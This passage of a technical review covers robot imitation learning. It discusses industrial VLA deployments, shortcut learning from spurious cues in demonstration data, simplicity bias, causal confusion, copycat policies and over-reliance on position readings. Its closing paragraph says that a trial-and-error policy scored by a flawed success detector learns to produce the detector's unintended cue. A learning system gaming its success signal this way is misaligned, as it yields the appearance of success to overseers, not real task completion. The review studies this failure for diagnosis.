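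They also tried other methods on the same steps, with 150 trials per method and step. Their own controllers succeeded more than 99% of the time. ACT with full camera images and a fine-tuned π0.5 both did worse, and on cable insertion both did worse than even a hand-written program. Cables that were already soldered often distracted the full-image policies. When picking up motors, both reached the part but often gripped it at the wrong angle. Neither adapted when tested on soldering at a hole that appeared in none of the demonstrations, and changing the written instruction did not change what π0.5 did.

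This comparison favours the company's own design, because the company had refined it for over a year and π0.5 had less than 20 minutes of data per step. It provides little evidence of how π0.5 would do with ten hours of data. The short recording times also leave out most of the work that went into the successful system. Several earlier approaches had failed, including trial-and-error learning, which kept damaging the soldering iron and the cable tips.

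### Siemens: one model for the whole task

In *A Factory-Floor Deployment Case Study of VLA Pipelines for Industrial Packaging Task*, Zhu, Schmitt and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a single π0.5 model to do a whole packing job at a Siemens factory in Erlangen, Germany. A two-armed robot had to take from a pile a transparent bag holding a manual and a cable, then put it in a cardboard box, in the free space beside the main product. Nothing could stick up above the product, because the box had to close flat.

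The team first used a laboratory copy of the cell to work out how to do the task. People shake the bag so that its contents settle, then curl it to fit. Neither motion was easy to perform consistently by remote control, and shaking is also hard for a policy that has no memory of how often it has already shaken the bag. In the final method, one arm grips an empty part of the bag, lifts it so that gravity moves the contents down, and then inserts it. The other arm pushes in anything that protrudes and presses the bag flat. The team recorded about 900 episodes while developing this method. After that, recording was much faster and had fewer mistakes.

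On the factory floor, they had about two weeks and made the task harder in three rounds:

| Round | Condition of the bags | Episodes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Few bags, contents settled, all within easy reach | 693 |
| 2 | As before, but some bags need moving before the robot can grip them | 199 |
| 3 | Full pile, contents scrambled | 1,401 |
| Between rounds | Recovery from failed grasps, double picks and poor placement | 242 |

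That makes 2,535 episodes, or about ten hours. After each round, the team removed faulty recordings, retrained the model on everything collected so far and tested it. They moved on only when it succeeded at least 70% of the time.

For the final tests, the robot had to empty a bin of 30 bags, with one minute for each attempt. The final success rates "did not meet expectations". The team sorted the failures from two tests under full production conditions, and some attempts contained more than one error:

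| Failure | Share of failed attempts | Typical cause |
|---|---|---|
| Contents left on top of the product | 65% | Small part hidden under the manual, or cable caught on it |
| Several bags picked up | 23% | Edges of transparent bags hard to tell apart |
| Bag not fully in the box | 15% | Wrist camera's view blocked, or a bad grip earlier |
| Poor or failed grasp | 15% | Gripper too shallow or at a bad angle |

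Zhu and colleagues give no overall success rate. The percentages for the separate tests fit either 13 or 26 failures in each. If there were 30 attempts, the success rate would be around 57% with 13 failures, or 13% with 26.

A large share of the failures came from cameras with a poor view of the relevant objects. More demonstrations can't fix that, because the images don't contain the information the policy needs. In the recovery episodes, the operators had steered the robot into failures themselves, and these may have differed from the failures the policy got into.

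### What the two studies can be compared on

Neuromeka's system used about 32 minutes of recordings for its three learned steps and almost never failed, while Siemens used ten hours and fell short. The tasks are too different for these results to show that a scheduler with a few small policies is better than a VLA. Neuromeka's robot takes each cable from a holder and inserts it into a board held in a fixture. The Siemens robot has to separate soft, transparent bags in a pile, and dividing the job into steps wouldn't make their edges any easier to see. Neuromeka also spent more than a year on development, while Siemens spent two weeks on site. Neither company ran both designs on the same task with equal data and equal tuning time, as a fair test would require.

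The studies are more informative about repairs. Kim and colleagues could trace both of their failures to one success signal and add a half-second check without retraining anything. In the Siemens system, a single model controls everything from the first grasp to the final press, so a bad grip may not show up until later, when the bag doesn't fit in the box. Zhu and colleagues want to measure success separately for each part of the task in future, which is much easier with a scheduler that has separate steps.

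## How an unintended cue gets into the data and the model

When a person records demonstrations, the cameras also record the rest of the cell, such as the trays, the lighting and the people walking past. If any of these changes along with the task, the policy can use it to identify which task to do.

### The two-tray example

Suppose a robot takes a part from a tray and puts it into a left or right fixture, depending on a written instruction. An engineer records 100 demonstrations of each job, the left-fixture ones on one day and the right-fixture ones on the next. Nearly all the parts arrive in blue trays on the first day and in grey trays on the second.

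| | Blue tray | Grey tray | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left fixture | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Right fixture | 5 | 95 | 100 |

A policy that follows the instruction chooses the correct fixture in all 200 demonstrations. A policy that uses only the tray colour, going left for blue and right for grey, chooses correctly in 190 of them, or 95%. If the plant later mixes the trays at random, the second policy will be correct only 50% of the time.

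A held-out test is unlikely to reveal this. If the engineer sets aside 40 demonstrations at random, the tray rule gets about 38 of them right, and two mistakes in 40 look like ordinary errors. In about one draw out of ten, the 40 include no exceptions, and the tray rule scores 100%.

*Mutual information* measures how much the tray reveals about the job. Its unit is the *bit*, the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. With u for the job and v for the tray colour, it is

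I(u, v) = Σ p(u, v) log₂ [ p(u, v) / (p(u) p(v)) ]

Each of the two common combinations makes up 0.475 of the data, and each of the two rare ones 0.025. If the colours were random, all four would make up 0.25. So

I = 2 × 0.475 × log₂(0.475/0.25) + 2 × 0.025 × log₂(0.025/0.25) ≈ 0.88 − 0.17 = 0.71 bits

Choosing between two equally common jobs takes one bit of information, so the tray colour supplies 71% of the information that should come from the instruction. The figure would be 0% if tray colours were random and 100% if each job always had its own colour.

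The recording schedule created this correlation, which *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* would call *sampling-induced*. A *world-induced* correlation already exists where the data come from. For example, if one worn mould produces most of a foundry's cracked castings, the mould number stamped on a casting predicts cracks. A random sample of the foundry's output would still contain that correlation, and a model that relied on it would work until somebody replaced the mould. A better recording schedule prevents only sampling-induced correlations.

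### Datasets made of separate parts

Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, extend this reasoning to large datasets. They divide what the robot observes into task-relevant factors u, such as the instruction and the object's position, and irrelevant factors v, such as the camera viewpoint and the background. The right movement depends only on u. A policy has learned a shortcut if its movements also depend on v, which can happen when u and v are not independent in the training data:

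p(u, v) ≠ p(u) p(v)

Large robot datasets usually combine parts that different people collected in different places. Xing and colleagues consider two parts of equal size and assume that u and v are independent within each part. They measure the link between u and v in the combined data by *normalised mutual information*, which is 0 if there is no link and 1 if each factor completely determines the other:

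Ī(u, v) = 2 I(u, v) / (H(u) + H(v))

H is the *entropy* of a factor, which measures its variety in bits. A factor that never changes has an entropy of 0, one with two equally likely values has 1 bit, and one with four has 2 bits.

Suppose the two parts have no task and no viewpoint in common. The normalised mutual information then follows in three steps:

1. A task with probability p₁(u) in the first part has half that probability in the combined data. Halving a probability adds one bit to −log₂ p, so H(u) = (H(u₁) + H(u₂))/2 + 1. The same holds for v.
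2. A combination from the first part has probability p₁(u) p₁(v)/2 in the combined data. If u and v were independent there, it would be p₁(u)/2 × p₁(v)/2, which is half as much. The ratio is 2 for every combination in either part, and log₂ 2 = 1, so I(u, v) is exactly 1 bit.
3. With C for the sum of the four entropies within the parts, H(u₁) + H(u₂) + H(v₁) + H(v₂), the denominator is C/2 + 2. Therefore

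Ī(u, v) = 2 / (C/2 + 2) = 4 / (C + 4)

If each part contains one task filmed from one viewpoint, C is 0 and the result is 1, so the viewpoint fully identifies the task. If each part contains four equally common tasks and four equally common viewpoints, each entropy is 2 bits, C is 8, and the result is 4/12, or 1/3.

Even with the extra variety, the viewpoint reveals which part of the dataset an example came from. This one bit of shared information narrows eight tasks to four. The normalised figure falls because the policy now needs the instruction to choose among those four. Reducing the shared information itself requires the parts to overlap, for instance by showing the same tasks from the same viewpoints.

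Xing and colleagues also give an upper limit on Ī for overlapping parts, but it is too optimistic. It is zero whenever both parts contain the same tasks and viewpoints, regardless of how often each occurs. Suppose one part has 95% left-fixture jobs and 95% blue trays, and the other has 5% of each. Both parts contain both jobs and both colours, so the limit is zero, but in the combined data the job and the tray still share 0.55 bits. An engineer therefore has to count how often each combination occurs, not just check that all of them are present, since all four are present in the two-tray example too.

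### What the largest open dataset looks like

Open X-Embodiment is a collection of more than a million robot episodes that many developers use to pretrain policies. Xing and colleagues examined a commonly used selection of 27 datasets from it. They ran the first image of each episode through pretrained image networks and measured the distances between the resulting features.

All 27 datasets were much less varied than the collections used to train image models, such as ImageNet. Even DROID, a recent dataset meant to be diverse, scored several orders of magnitude lower on diversity. The size of the gap depends heavily on the diversity measure, which is exponential in the distance between features, but the ranking is more reliable. Most of the datasets also contained fewer than ten tasks.

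The datasets had little in common. Of 182,158 tasks, only 165 occurred in more than one dataset, and only 13 of the 351 pairs of datasets (3.7%) shared any task. These counts appear to include each wording of an instruction as a separate task, so the true overlap is probably larger. The instructions in different datasets were fairly close in meaning, by one measure, but the images formed separate clusters with minimal overlap.

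Correlations can also arise within a single dataset. In a dataset from a Berkeley laboratory, people's activity changed the background over time as the tasks also changed, so certain tasks went with certain backgrounds. In one from Carnegie Mellon, each scene had its own tasks. In a third, Language Table, the lighting changed occasionally, but independently of the task, so the changes did no harm. A factory that records one job on Monday and another on Tuesday risks creating the same kind of correlation as the Berkeley laboratory.

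Policies trained on Open X-Embodiment sometimes carry out the wrong task. In a simulator, Xing and colleagues told three of them to put a spoon on a towel, a task from one of the datasets. All three consistently went to pick up a Coke can, a task that occurs only in a different one. This suggests that something in the scene outweighed the instruction, but Xing and colleagues don't identify what.

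### Swapping the camera angle

Xing and colleagues tested their theory under controlled conditions in LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. They chose ten tasks in which the arm has to pick up a bowl, which starts in a different place in each task, and put it on a red plate. They removed a second bowl from the scenes, so the robot had only one to pick up. Then they divided some of the tasks into two groups and showed each group from its own range of camera angles, with 200 demonstrations per task.

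For the test, they swapped the angles. This is a *crossed test*, a trial that pairs a task with the cue that accompanied a different task in training. The *shortcut rate* is the share of crossed trials in which the robot follows the cue instead of the instruction. Xing and colleagues used a similar measure, the *shortcut degree*. People watched a video of each trial and scored it 1 for a clear shortcut, 0.5 for an unclear case and 0 for none. The shortcut degree is the average of these scores.

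They tested Diffusion Policy, which receives no instruction, and two VLAs, the small MiniVLA and a fine-tuned π0. In the worst conditions, all three relied entirely on the camera angle and never succeeded in a crossed test. The gripper went to where the bowl had been in training, even though the bowl was visible elsewhere. Widening each range of angles, or moving the two ranges closer together, reduced the shortcut degree and eventually raised the success rate above zero. The policies stopped going to the wrong place before they learned to complete the right task.

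Using more bowl positions in each group also helped the two VLAs, but not Diffusion Policy. Xing and colleagues attribute the difference to Diffusion Policy receiving no instruction, which makes it harder to learn which features of the image matter.

These results support the direction the theory predicts, but they don't show how often the problem occurs in practice. The researchers deliberately chose angles near the point where each policy's behaviour changed, and they used different settings for each policy, so the results also can't be used to rank the three policies.

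In one experiment, more viewpoints made the policy worse. The researchers went from two viewpoints to ten, one for each of the ten tasks, and MiniVLA's success in crossed tests fell to zero. This happened because the viewpoint then gave more information about the task. With two viewpoints and five tasks at each, the viewpoint gives 1 bit, and Ī is 0.46. With ten viewpoints and one task at each, it gives log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits, and Ī is 1. More viewpoints help only if the robot sees each task from several of them. Likewise, trays in ten colours would make the two-tray problem worse if the engineer used a separate colour for each of ten jobs.

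The same thing happens on physical robots. Xing and colleagues fine-tuned π0 on 20 demonstrations of placing a tissue bag, all from a left camera, and 20 of placing a snack bag, all from a right camera. Both bags were on the table every time. With the cameras swapped, π0 succeeded in 20% of trials and had a shortcut degree of 0.6. The shortcut degree fell to zero after they added demonstrations of a third object from both cameras.

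Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), a separate group, repeated the LIBERO test with their own VLA in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead*. Without any countermeasure, the VLA never completed the requested task from the swapped angle, and its shortcut degree was 0.73. On a physical robot, where the viewpoint had been correlated with the target object's colour, the same kind of policy succeeded in 29.7% of crossed trials and had a shortcut degree of 47.2%, so the shortcut doesn't account for a substantial share of the failures.

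### Why training prefers the cue

In the two-tray example, the instruction fits the data better than the tray does. Training may still produce a policy that relies on the tray because of *simplicity bias*, the tendency of training to find simple rules first.

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) showed in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* that a network can rely entirely on the simpler of two cues. They placed a handwritten 0 above a picture of a car or a handwritten 1 above a picture of a truck, and trained networks to distinguish the two combinations. Either the digit or the vehicle was enough to tell them apart. When the researchers shuffled the digits among the test pictures, the networks did no better than chance, but shuffling the vehicles made no difference. The networks had learned nothing useful about cars and trucks because the digits were easier to distinguish.

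The bias persisted even when the simple feature was less accurate. Shah and colleagues built artificial data in which, at the usual setting, the simplest feature could give the right answer 95% of the time and each more complicated feature could give it 100% of the time. The networks still relied on the simplest feature. The percentages are the same as for the tray and the instruction, but the data were far simpler than a robot's camera images.

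A network doesn't always end up relying on the feature it learned first. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) describes image networks that learned colour first but ended up favouring shape. It also cites evidence that complicated features still play a role in networks that mainly use simple ones. So simplicity bias makes a shortcut more likely, but not certain.

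#### Features that vary a lot

Xing and colleagues add that training favours features with a large spread of values. They show this for a linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results:

output = w₁u + w₂v + b

With a squared loss and both weights starting at zero, the first training step changes each weight in proportion to the covariance between its input and the right answer. This covariance grows with the spread of the input.

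Suppose the correct answer is +1 for the left fixture and −1 for the right one. The instruction sets its input u to the same values, but the tray fills much of the picture and sets its input v to +10 or −10. The covariance with the correct answer is 1 for the instruction and 10 × (0.95 − 0.05) = 9 for the tray, so the tray's weight grows nine times as fast. The tray's input is also ten times as large, so after the first step the tray has 90 times as much influence on the output.

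With a suitable step size, the tray removes most of the error almost at once, leaving little for the instruction to correct. This linear model would eventually rely on the instruction alone, because only the instruction fits all 200 demonstrations, but it would take hundreds more steps for the instruction to outweigh the tray. Xing and colleagues suggest that the same effect explains why policies trained on Open X-Embodiment neglect instructions, since the images differ much more between datasets than the instructions do. This is a hypothesis, as a linear model is much simpler than a VLA.

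#### How much data it takes to abandon the cue

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, offer a way to calculate when a network will switch from a simple cue to a more accurate rule. They propose that training favours the rule p with the lowest total cost:

cost(p) = L(p) + N × D(p)

L(p) is the number of bits needed to describe the rule, N is the number of training examples, and D(p) is the average number of extra bits per example needed to correct the rule's predictions. The first term dominates when there is little data, which favors a simple rule. The second term grows with N, so accuracy matters more as the amount of data increases.

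For the tray rule, D is 0.29 bits, the part of the one-bit choice that the tray does not determine. For the instruction rule, D is 0. Over 200 demonstrations, mistakes therefore add about 57 bits to the tray rule's total. If the instruction rule takes 100 bits more to describe (an invented figure), the tray rule still has the lower total, and this remains true up to about 350 demonstrations. If the tray matched the job only 80% of the time, D would be 0.72 and the instruction rule would have the lower total after about 140 demonstrations. If the tray matched every time, D would be 0 and the tray rule would keep the lower total however many demonstrations were recorded. Changing the trays during recording can therefore help more than recording for longer.

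Marty and colleagues tested the theory on pictures of handwritten digits with added colours and watermarks. Across different settings, the dataset sizes at which networks switched features correlated closely with the predicted sizes (0.976, where 1 is perfect). However, the networks switched gradually, while the theory predicts a sudden change.

More data with the same correlations can also lead a model to learn the wrong cue. When a complicated set of watermarks predicted the label better than the digit's shape did, networks relied on the shape after training on a moderate number of pictures, but on the watermarks after training on more.

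The networks in these experiments started from random values, whereas a VLA starts from a pretrained backbone. Marty and colleagues suggest that pretraining makes complicated rules easier to learn because the model already contains part of them. They didn't test this, but if it is right, models with different backbones could learn different rules from the same demonstrations.

#### When several rules fit equally well

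If all 200 trays had matched their jobs, the tray rule and the instruction rule would have scored the same on every training and held-out example. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training process *underspecified* if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data. The model it produces then depends on arbitrary choices, such as the *random seed*, a number that sets the random parts of training, including the initial parameters.

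Researchers trained models that differed only in such choices, then tested them under changed conditions. The models scored similarly on held-out data but behaved differently in the new tests. This happened in image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records.

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from a conflict in the data themselves. They cite a model for diagnosing skin cancer that relied on the ink surgeons had drawn around suspicious spots. The ink reflected the doctors' judgement, which may have drawn on information that wasn't in the picture, so the model with the best possible score would have to use it. Retraining that model with a new seed would produce the same fault, whereas retraining in an underspecified process may produce a model with a different fault or none.

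The two-tray example can turn into such a conflict if the operator records the instructions carelessly. If the recorded instruction is wrong in 6% of the demonstrations, it predicts the movement 94% of the time, less often than the tray does. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* reports that models tend to learn shortcuts when the relevant features are noisier than the spurious ones, and that very large models may memorise the examples that contradict the cue. A large policy could therefore follow the tray in 190 demonstrations, memorise the other ten, and reach a perfect training score without using the instruction.

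### The same data with different backbones

If the data alone decided whether a policy learns a shortcut, all policies trained on the same demonstrations would behave alike. Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026), in *When Listening Becomes Easier*, tested this with two of the LIBERO tasks, each shown from its own camera angle. They trained six VLAs on the same data, three times each with different seeds. These are the averages with the largest difference in angle and before any countermeasure:

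| Policy | Success in training combinations | Success in crossed tests | Shortcut rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 62% | 10% | 0% |
| SmolVLA without pretraining on actions | 34% | 4% | 17% |
| SmolVLA with an older backbone | 37% | 4% | 45% |
| π0 | 70% | 0% | 99% |
| π0.5 | 66% | 0% | 100% |
| MiniVLA | 50% | 0% | 100% |

The same demonstrations produced shortcut rates from 0% to 100%, so the data alone don't determine how often a model takes the shortcut. The high rates for π0 and π0.5 fit Neuromeka's finding that its fine-tuned π0.5 behaved the same way when the written instruction changed.

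SmolVLA had a 0% shortcut rate, but it succeeded in only 10% of crossed tests. In the other 90% it failed without going to the wrong location. The researchers counted a shortcut when the gripper first closed nearer to the wrong bowl position than to the right one, so a robot that fails in any other way also scores 0%. A buyer comparing policies therefore needs both the shortcut rate and the success rate.

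The shortcut rate also depended on the random seed. For SmolVLA without pretraining on actions, the rate averaged 17% across three runs, with a standard deviation of 28 points. Two runs near 0% and one near 50% would give those figures. An engineer who trained this policy only once could easily have concluded that it was safe.

SmolVLA and π0 have different backbones and pretraining, and SmolVLA normally keeps its backbone fixed during fine-tuning, so comparing the two doesn't show which difference is responsible. Gerigk and colleagues therefore also changed only the backbone within SmolVLA. Most replacements made it worse, and the variant with PaliGemma, the backbone of π0, was the most prone to shortcuts. Qwen2.5-VL had the best general benchmark scores of the backbones they tried, but it led to a high shortcut rate and little success. General ability with images and text is therefore a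 poor guide to how well a policy will follow instructions.

To find where the policies differ, the researchers took π0, SmolVLA and the version of SmolVLA with the older backbone, and blocked the action-producing part of each from using the images at one layer at a time. In all three, the images pushed the action towards the cue in the early layers. In SmolVLA, which avoided the shortcut, later layers used the instruction to push the action back. In the other two, which were more prone to the shortcut, this correction was weak or went the wrong way. The researchers used this finding to develop task scrubbing, a training method that increases the influence of the instruction.

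A good backbone doesn't protect against every cue. Gerigk and colleagues recorded 100 demonstrations of a physical two-armed robot placing a cup on a left target and 100 of it placing one on a right target. When only the cup's colour matched the target side, SmolVLA had a shortcut rate of 0% and succeeded in 77.5% of crossed tests. They then added a blue towel to the background of all the left-target demonstrations. SmolVLA's shortcut rate rose to 27.5% and its success rate fell to 47.5%, while the shortcut rate of the version with the older backbone rose from 17.5% to 100%.

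Each of these results comes from one trained policy and 40 crossed trials, and the study covered only two tasks. Even so, the towel test shows that a policy with a shortcut rate of 0% for some cues can still follow a different combination of cues. A factory that chooses a backbone for its low shortcut rate still has to test it with the trays, lighting and backgrounds of its own cell.

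## Cues from the robot's own movement and from success signals

Some cues come from the robot itself, such as the command it has just carried out, its joint angles, or a signal that it has finished. Unlike a tray or a lamp, these cues depend on the robot's movement. During a demonstration, they correlate with the right action because the person demonstrating is skilled. Once the policy is in control, its own movements produce the cues, so the correlation can break even if nobody changes anything in the cell.

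### When more input makes a policy worse

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the standard example. Two identical networks learn to drive from the same recordings. Network A's input shows the windscreen and the dashboard, while network B's input has the dashboard masked out. A light on the dashboard comes on whenever the driver brakes. Drivers usually brake for many frames in a row, so the light predicts the driver's action in almost every frame, and network A learns to brake when the light is on. On the road, the light comes on only after the car has started to brake, so network A never starts braking. Network B cannot use the light, so it has to rely on cues such as a pedestrian in front of the car, and it drives well.

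This is *causal confusion*, in which a policy relies on a cue that accompanies the right action but isn't the reason for it. Here the cue is an effect of braking. In a factory, a gripper's status lamp could cause the same problem if it is in view of the wrist camera.

A policy's own history can be a misleading cue, like the brake light. De Haan and colleagues reproduce results from Dequan Wang and others, who trained driving policies in the video game Grand Theft Auto V with and without a record of the car's past positions. The policy with the record predicted held-out demonstrations better, but when it drove, it covered little more than half the distance the other policy did, needed more than twice as many interventions and had almost twice as many collisions.

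De Haan and colleagues produced the effect deliberately by adding the previous action to the input in five simple control tasks and video games. In Pong, they displayed the previous action as a small number on the screen. The policy trained with the number had a lower loss on held-out demonstrations than the one trained without it but scored fewer points in the game, so an engineer choosing by held-out loss would pick the worse policy.

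### Searching for the real causes

Their remedy is to train policies for every possible set of causes and then find out which one works. Suppose the input consists of n separate factors, such as the pedestrian, the road and the brake light. A mask G holds a 1 for each factor the policy may use and a 0 for each it may not, so three factors give 2³ = 8 masks. One network f learns all the corresponding policies together, because training draws a new random mask for each example:

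π_G(X) = f(X ⊙ G, G)

Here X ⊙ G is the input with the forbidden factors set to zero. After training, an engineer can fix the mask to get a policy that uses only the allowed factors.

Held-out demonstrations can't identify the right mask, since the brake light predicts them so well. De Haan and colleagues therefore choose by *intervention*, which means changing something on purpose and observing the result. They do this in one of two ways:

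- **Running the policies.** The program runs a policy with one mask for a whole episode and records its total score. From several such episodes, it estimates how much each factor raises or lowers the score, and it then tries the more promising masks more often.
- **Asking the expert.** The program collects situations in which the masks lead to very different actions, asks the expert what to do there, and keeps the mask that agrees best.

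The factors have to be estimated separately because the number of masks doubles with each added factor. The Pong policy used 30 factors, which gives about a billion masks. In the two simplest tasks, running the policies identified the true causes within tens of episodes. Asking the expert also worked in those tasks, but not in the video games.

The method depends on having separate factors. When the researchers mixed the inputs of one task together, so that each number depended on all the factors, the results got worse. Camera images are mixed in this way, so another network first has to separate them into factors, and tray colour may not be one of them. *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion* (2025) applies the same idea to ACT, the action-chunking policy, by masking its image features and choosing the mask with the best score. On a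 factory arm, testing a bad mask means making real movements that might break something.

### Policies that copy themselves

Suppose a ten-second demonstration records 20 commands a second, and the gripper command is "open" for the first 120 commands and "closed" for the other 80. A policy that starts with "open" and then repeats the previous command predicts 199 of the 200 commands correctly. When the policy controls the robot, it never closes the gripper, because no person is there to give the first "closed" command.

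Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, call this the *copycat problem*. They expect it when the demonstrator's actions change slowly and the policy can work out the previous action from its inputs. Two successive camera images are enough for that, so the problem can arise without a log of past commands.

To detect copying, they trained a small network to predict each action from the nine before it. If a policy copies its own past actions, its actions are easier to predict than the demonstrator's. They found this for all six simulated robots they tested. The error in predicting the policy's actions was about 3 times smaller than for the demonstrator's on one robot and 38 times smaller on another. The policies that were easiest to predict generally performed worst, and some never started to move.

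Simply deleting the previous action from the policy's internal features would go too far, because the next action usually resembles it. Wen and colleagues instead trained a second network, the adversary, to recover the previous action from the features when it also knows the next one. The policy's encoder learns to make this difficult. With e_t for the features and a_t for the action at time t, training raises the entropy

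H(a_{t−1} | e_t, a_t)

This removes only the information about the previous action that is not also contained in the next one. The method improved performance on a variety of tasks and needed only the recorded demonstrations, whereas de Haan and colleagues' search needs new trials or an expert.

A simpler remedy is to hide the past positions in half of the training examples, as *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner* (2025) describes for self-driving cars. De Haan and colleagues tested similar random hiding, which helped in some of their tasks, but less than their search did.

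#### What changed with newer policies

A policy can also make too little use of its past actions. In *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction*, Torne, Tang and colleagues (2025) repeated the predictability test on newer policies. Policies trained with a plain squared loss copied their own past actions, but in diffusion policies the link between successive actions was roughly 10 to 100 times weaker than in the demonstrations. The researchers therefore trained the policy to output its past actions along with its future ones, which makes it keep track of what it has done. This improved performance by more than 60% on average in six simulated tasks, compared with the same policies without the addition.

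Sobol Mark, Liang and colleagues (2026) found in *BPP* that such additions help in some tasks but not in others. One of their simulated robots has to enter a seven-digit code on buttons. It needs to know how many it has already pressed, which the current image doesn't show. They added a loss that trained the policy to predict this number. The predictions became more accurate on unseen demonstrations, but success on the task fell from 56% to 19%.

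They attribute this to the histories in the training data. People rarely miss a button when demonstrating the task, but the robot sometimes does, which gives it a history unlike any in training. The policy had learned to count in a way that worked only for smooth demonstrations. Predicting longer action chunks reduced the problem but didn't remove it. Their remedy replaces the full history with a few past images of important events, such as each button press, which an image-and-text model selects. Two runs with different numbers of missed presses then look the same to the policy. In four tasks on real two-armed robots, its success rates were 70% higher than those of the best alternative. If that model fails to detect a press, however, the press is also missing from the policy's history.

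#### Lifting an empty gripper

A related error appears in VLAs on real robots. Liu, Sima and colleagues (2026), in *PerturBot*, fine-tuned π0.5 to put objects into containers, then made its gripper close on nothing. The robot lifted the empty gripper anyway in 82% of 50 trials. In the successful demonstrations, a lift had followed every closure, so the policy could predict the lift from the closure alone, without detecting whether the gripper held an object.

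This case is harder than the two-tray example, which contains ten demonstrations that contradict the cue. Here, the choice between lifting and not lifting has zero entropy, and adding more successful demonstrations doesn't change that. The rate of empty lifts was 86% with 125 demonstrations and 80% with 1,000, a difference well within the uncertainty of 50 trials.

Adding recordings of random movements and failed attempts, each labelled with what the robot actually did, reduced the rate to 44%. Combining these recordings with two other changes to the training data reduced it to 24%, and the robot still lifted objects it had really grasped in 92% of trials. These additions didn't teach the robot to open the gripper and try again, because nobody had recorded that.

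### Joint positions as a key to a memorised path

Most policies also receive *proprioception*, the robot's measurements of its own joint angles or gripper position. If the table is always at the same height, a policy can learn to close the gripper at a certain height without locating the part. It then uses the readings to track its place along a memorised path.

Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Do You Need Proprioceptive States in Visuomotor Policies?*, tested this with π0. They recorded 300 demonstrations of putting a pen into a holder, all on a table 80 cm high, then moved the table. These are the successes out of 30 trials at each height:

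| Position readings and wrist cameras | 72 cm | 80 cm | 90 cm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal readings, one camera | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| Readings shifted to match the table, one camera | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Training with up to 5 cm of random error in the height reading, one camera | 24 | 30 | 11 |
| No readings, one camera | 30 | 30 | 17 |
| No readings, two wide-angle cameras | 30 | 30 | 29 |

The second row shows the cause most clearly. The researchers changed only the gripper's height reading, and the policy worked again on both tables. The policy could evidently still use the images, but the unfamiliar reading had prevented it from doing so.

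Across three pick-and-place tasks, removing the readings and adding the wide-angle cameras raised average success from 0% to 85% at new heights. With the target object or the robot's arms moved 5 to 15 cm horizontally, average success rose from 6% to 64%. This second average also includes folding a shirt and fetching a bottle from a refrigerator, for which the robots kept their normal wrist cameras. ACT and Diffusion Policy showed a similar pattern to π0 on the pen task. Success under the training conditions hardly changed.

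The experiment is a severe case because every training recording used the same table height, which made the readings as reliable a cue as a tray colour that always matches the job. When the recordings instead covered ten heights from 75 to 84 cm, success at 72 and 90 cm reached only 12%. Both test heights lay outside the recorded range, so the result is weak evidence about heights within it.

Without the readings, a policy that outputs absolute positions can still memorise where the gripper should go. The policy succeeded at new heights only when it output movements relative to the gripper's current pose. Outputting relative changes in joint angle also failed, because the same change moves the gripper differently depending on the arm's starting posture.

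A fixed camera can also reveal absolute position. The pen policy never succeeded at a table height of 100 cm when it had an overhead camera, but always succeeded when that camera was removed. The wrist cameras move with the gripper, so their view of the pen stays much the same at any table height.

### What the robot loses without position readings

In a cell where the table is bolted to the floor, the policy with position readings succeeded as often as the one without them. Zhao and colleagues note that without the readings, a policy may need more fine-tuning when the background changes, and an idle second arm sometimes moves unexpectedly. Gerigk and colleagues warn more generally that other tasks may need the discarded input.

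Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *When would Vision-Proprioception Policies Fail in Robotic Manipulation?*, show that a robot's readings of its own movement can be useful if training doesn't lead the policy to neglect the images. When a gripper closes, only a few pixels change, but the reading for its opening changes a lot, so the policy learns to rely on the reading first. To see when this does harm, they ran an images-only policy on a simulated assembly task and let a policy with both inputs take over for ten time steps. This made little difference during steady movements, but success dropped noticeably when the robot had to locate a part or fit it to another.

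They therefore estimated the probability ρ that the robot was changing from one movement to another, and multiplied the training updates for the position readings by a factor proportional to 1 − ρ, so that the policy learned from the readings mainly during steady movements. Over eight simulated tasks, average success was 63% with images and position readings, 73% with images alone, and 81% with both inputs and the adjusted training. Removing the readings therefore raised success by ten percentage points, but keeping them and adjusting the training raised it by a further eight.

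Another solution is to keep the readings but measure them from a different starting point. Alvarez, Watanabe and colleagues (2026), in *When Absolute State Fails*, worked with a robot from the Japanese company Telexistence that slides along rails behind shop shelves and sets fallen bottles upright. They trained ACT on 2,500 episodes with three treatments of the rail position:

| Rail position | Success at trained positions | Success at new positions |
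|---|---|---|
| Absolute | 5% | 0% |
| Left out | 20% | 20% |
| Measured from the start of the episode | 50% | 25% |

In the third version, a program subtracts the starting position from every later reading. A robot that starts at 1,240 mm and moves to 1,250 mm gets the reading 10, as it would after the same move from any other point on the rail. At trained positions, this worked much better than leaving the reading out. At new positions, the difference between 25% and 20% is too small to be meaningful with so few trials. The policy with absolute positions moved so dangerously at new positions that the researchers stopped the test and scored it as zero.

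The three versions also expressed the robot's movements differently, so the reading may not account for the whole difference. Relative readings can't remove every cue of this kind. *Policy-Induced Hand Priors in Humanoid Dual-Arm Manipulation* (2026) examines whether the robot's starting pose can become a shortcut for choosing how to act.

### When the judge of success is wrong

A robot that learns by trial and error needs a score for every attempt. For many tasks, the score comes from a *success detector*, a model trained on pictures of finished and unfinished work to estimate the probability that the task is complete. Training then changes the robot's policy in whatever way raises this probability. If the detector relies on an unintended cue, the policy learns to produce that cue.

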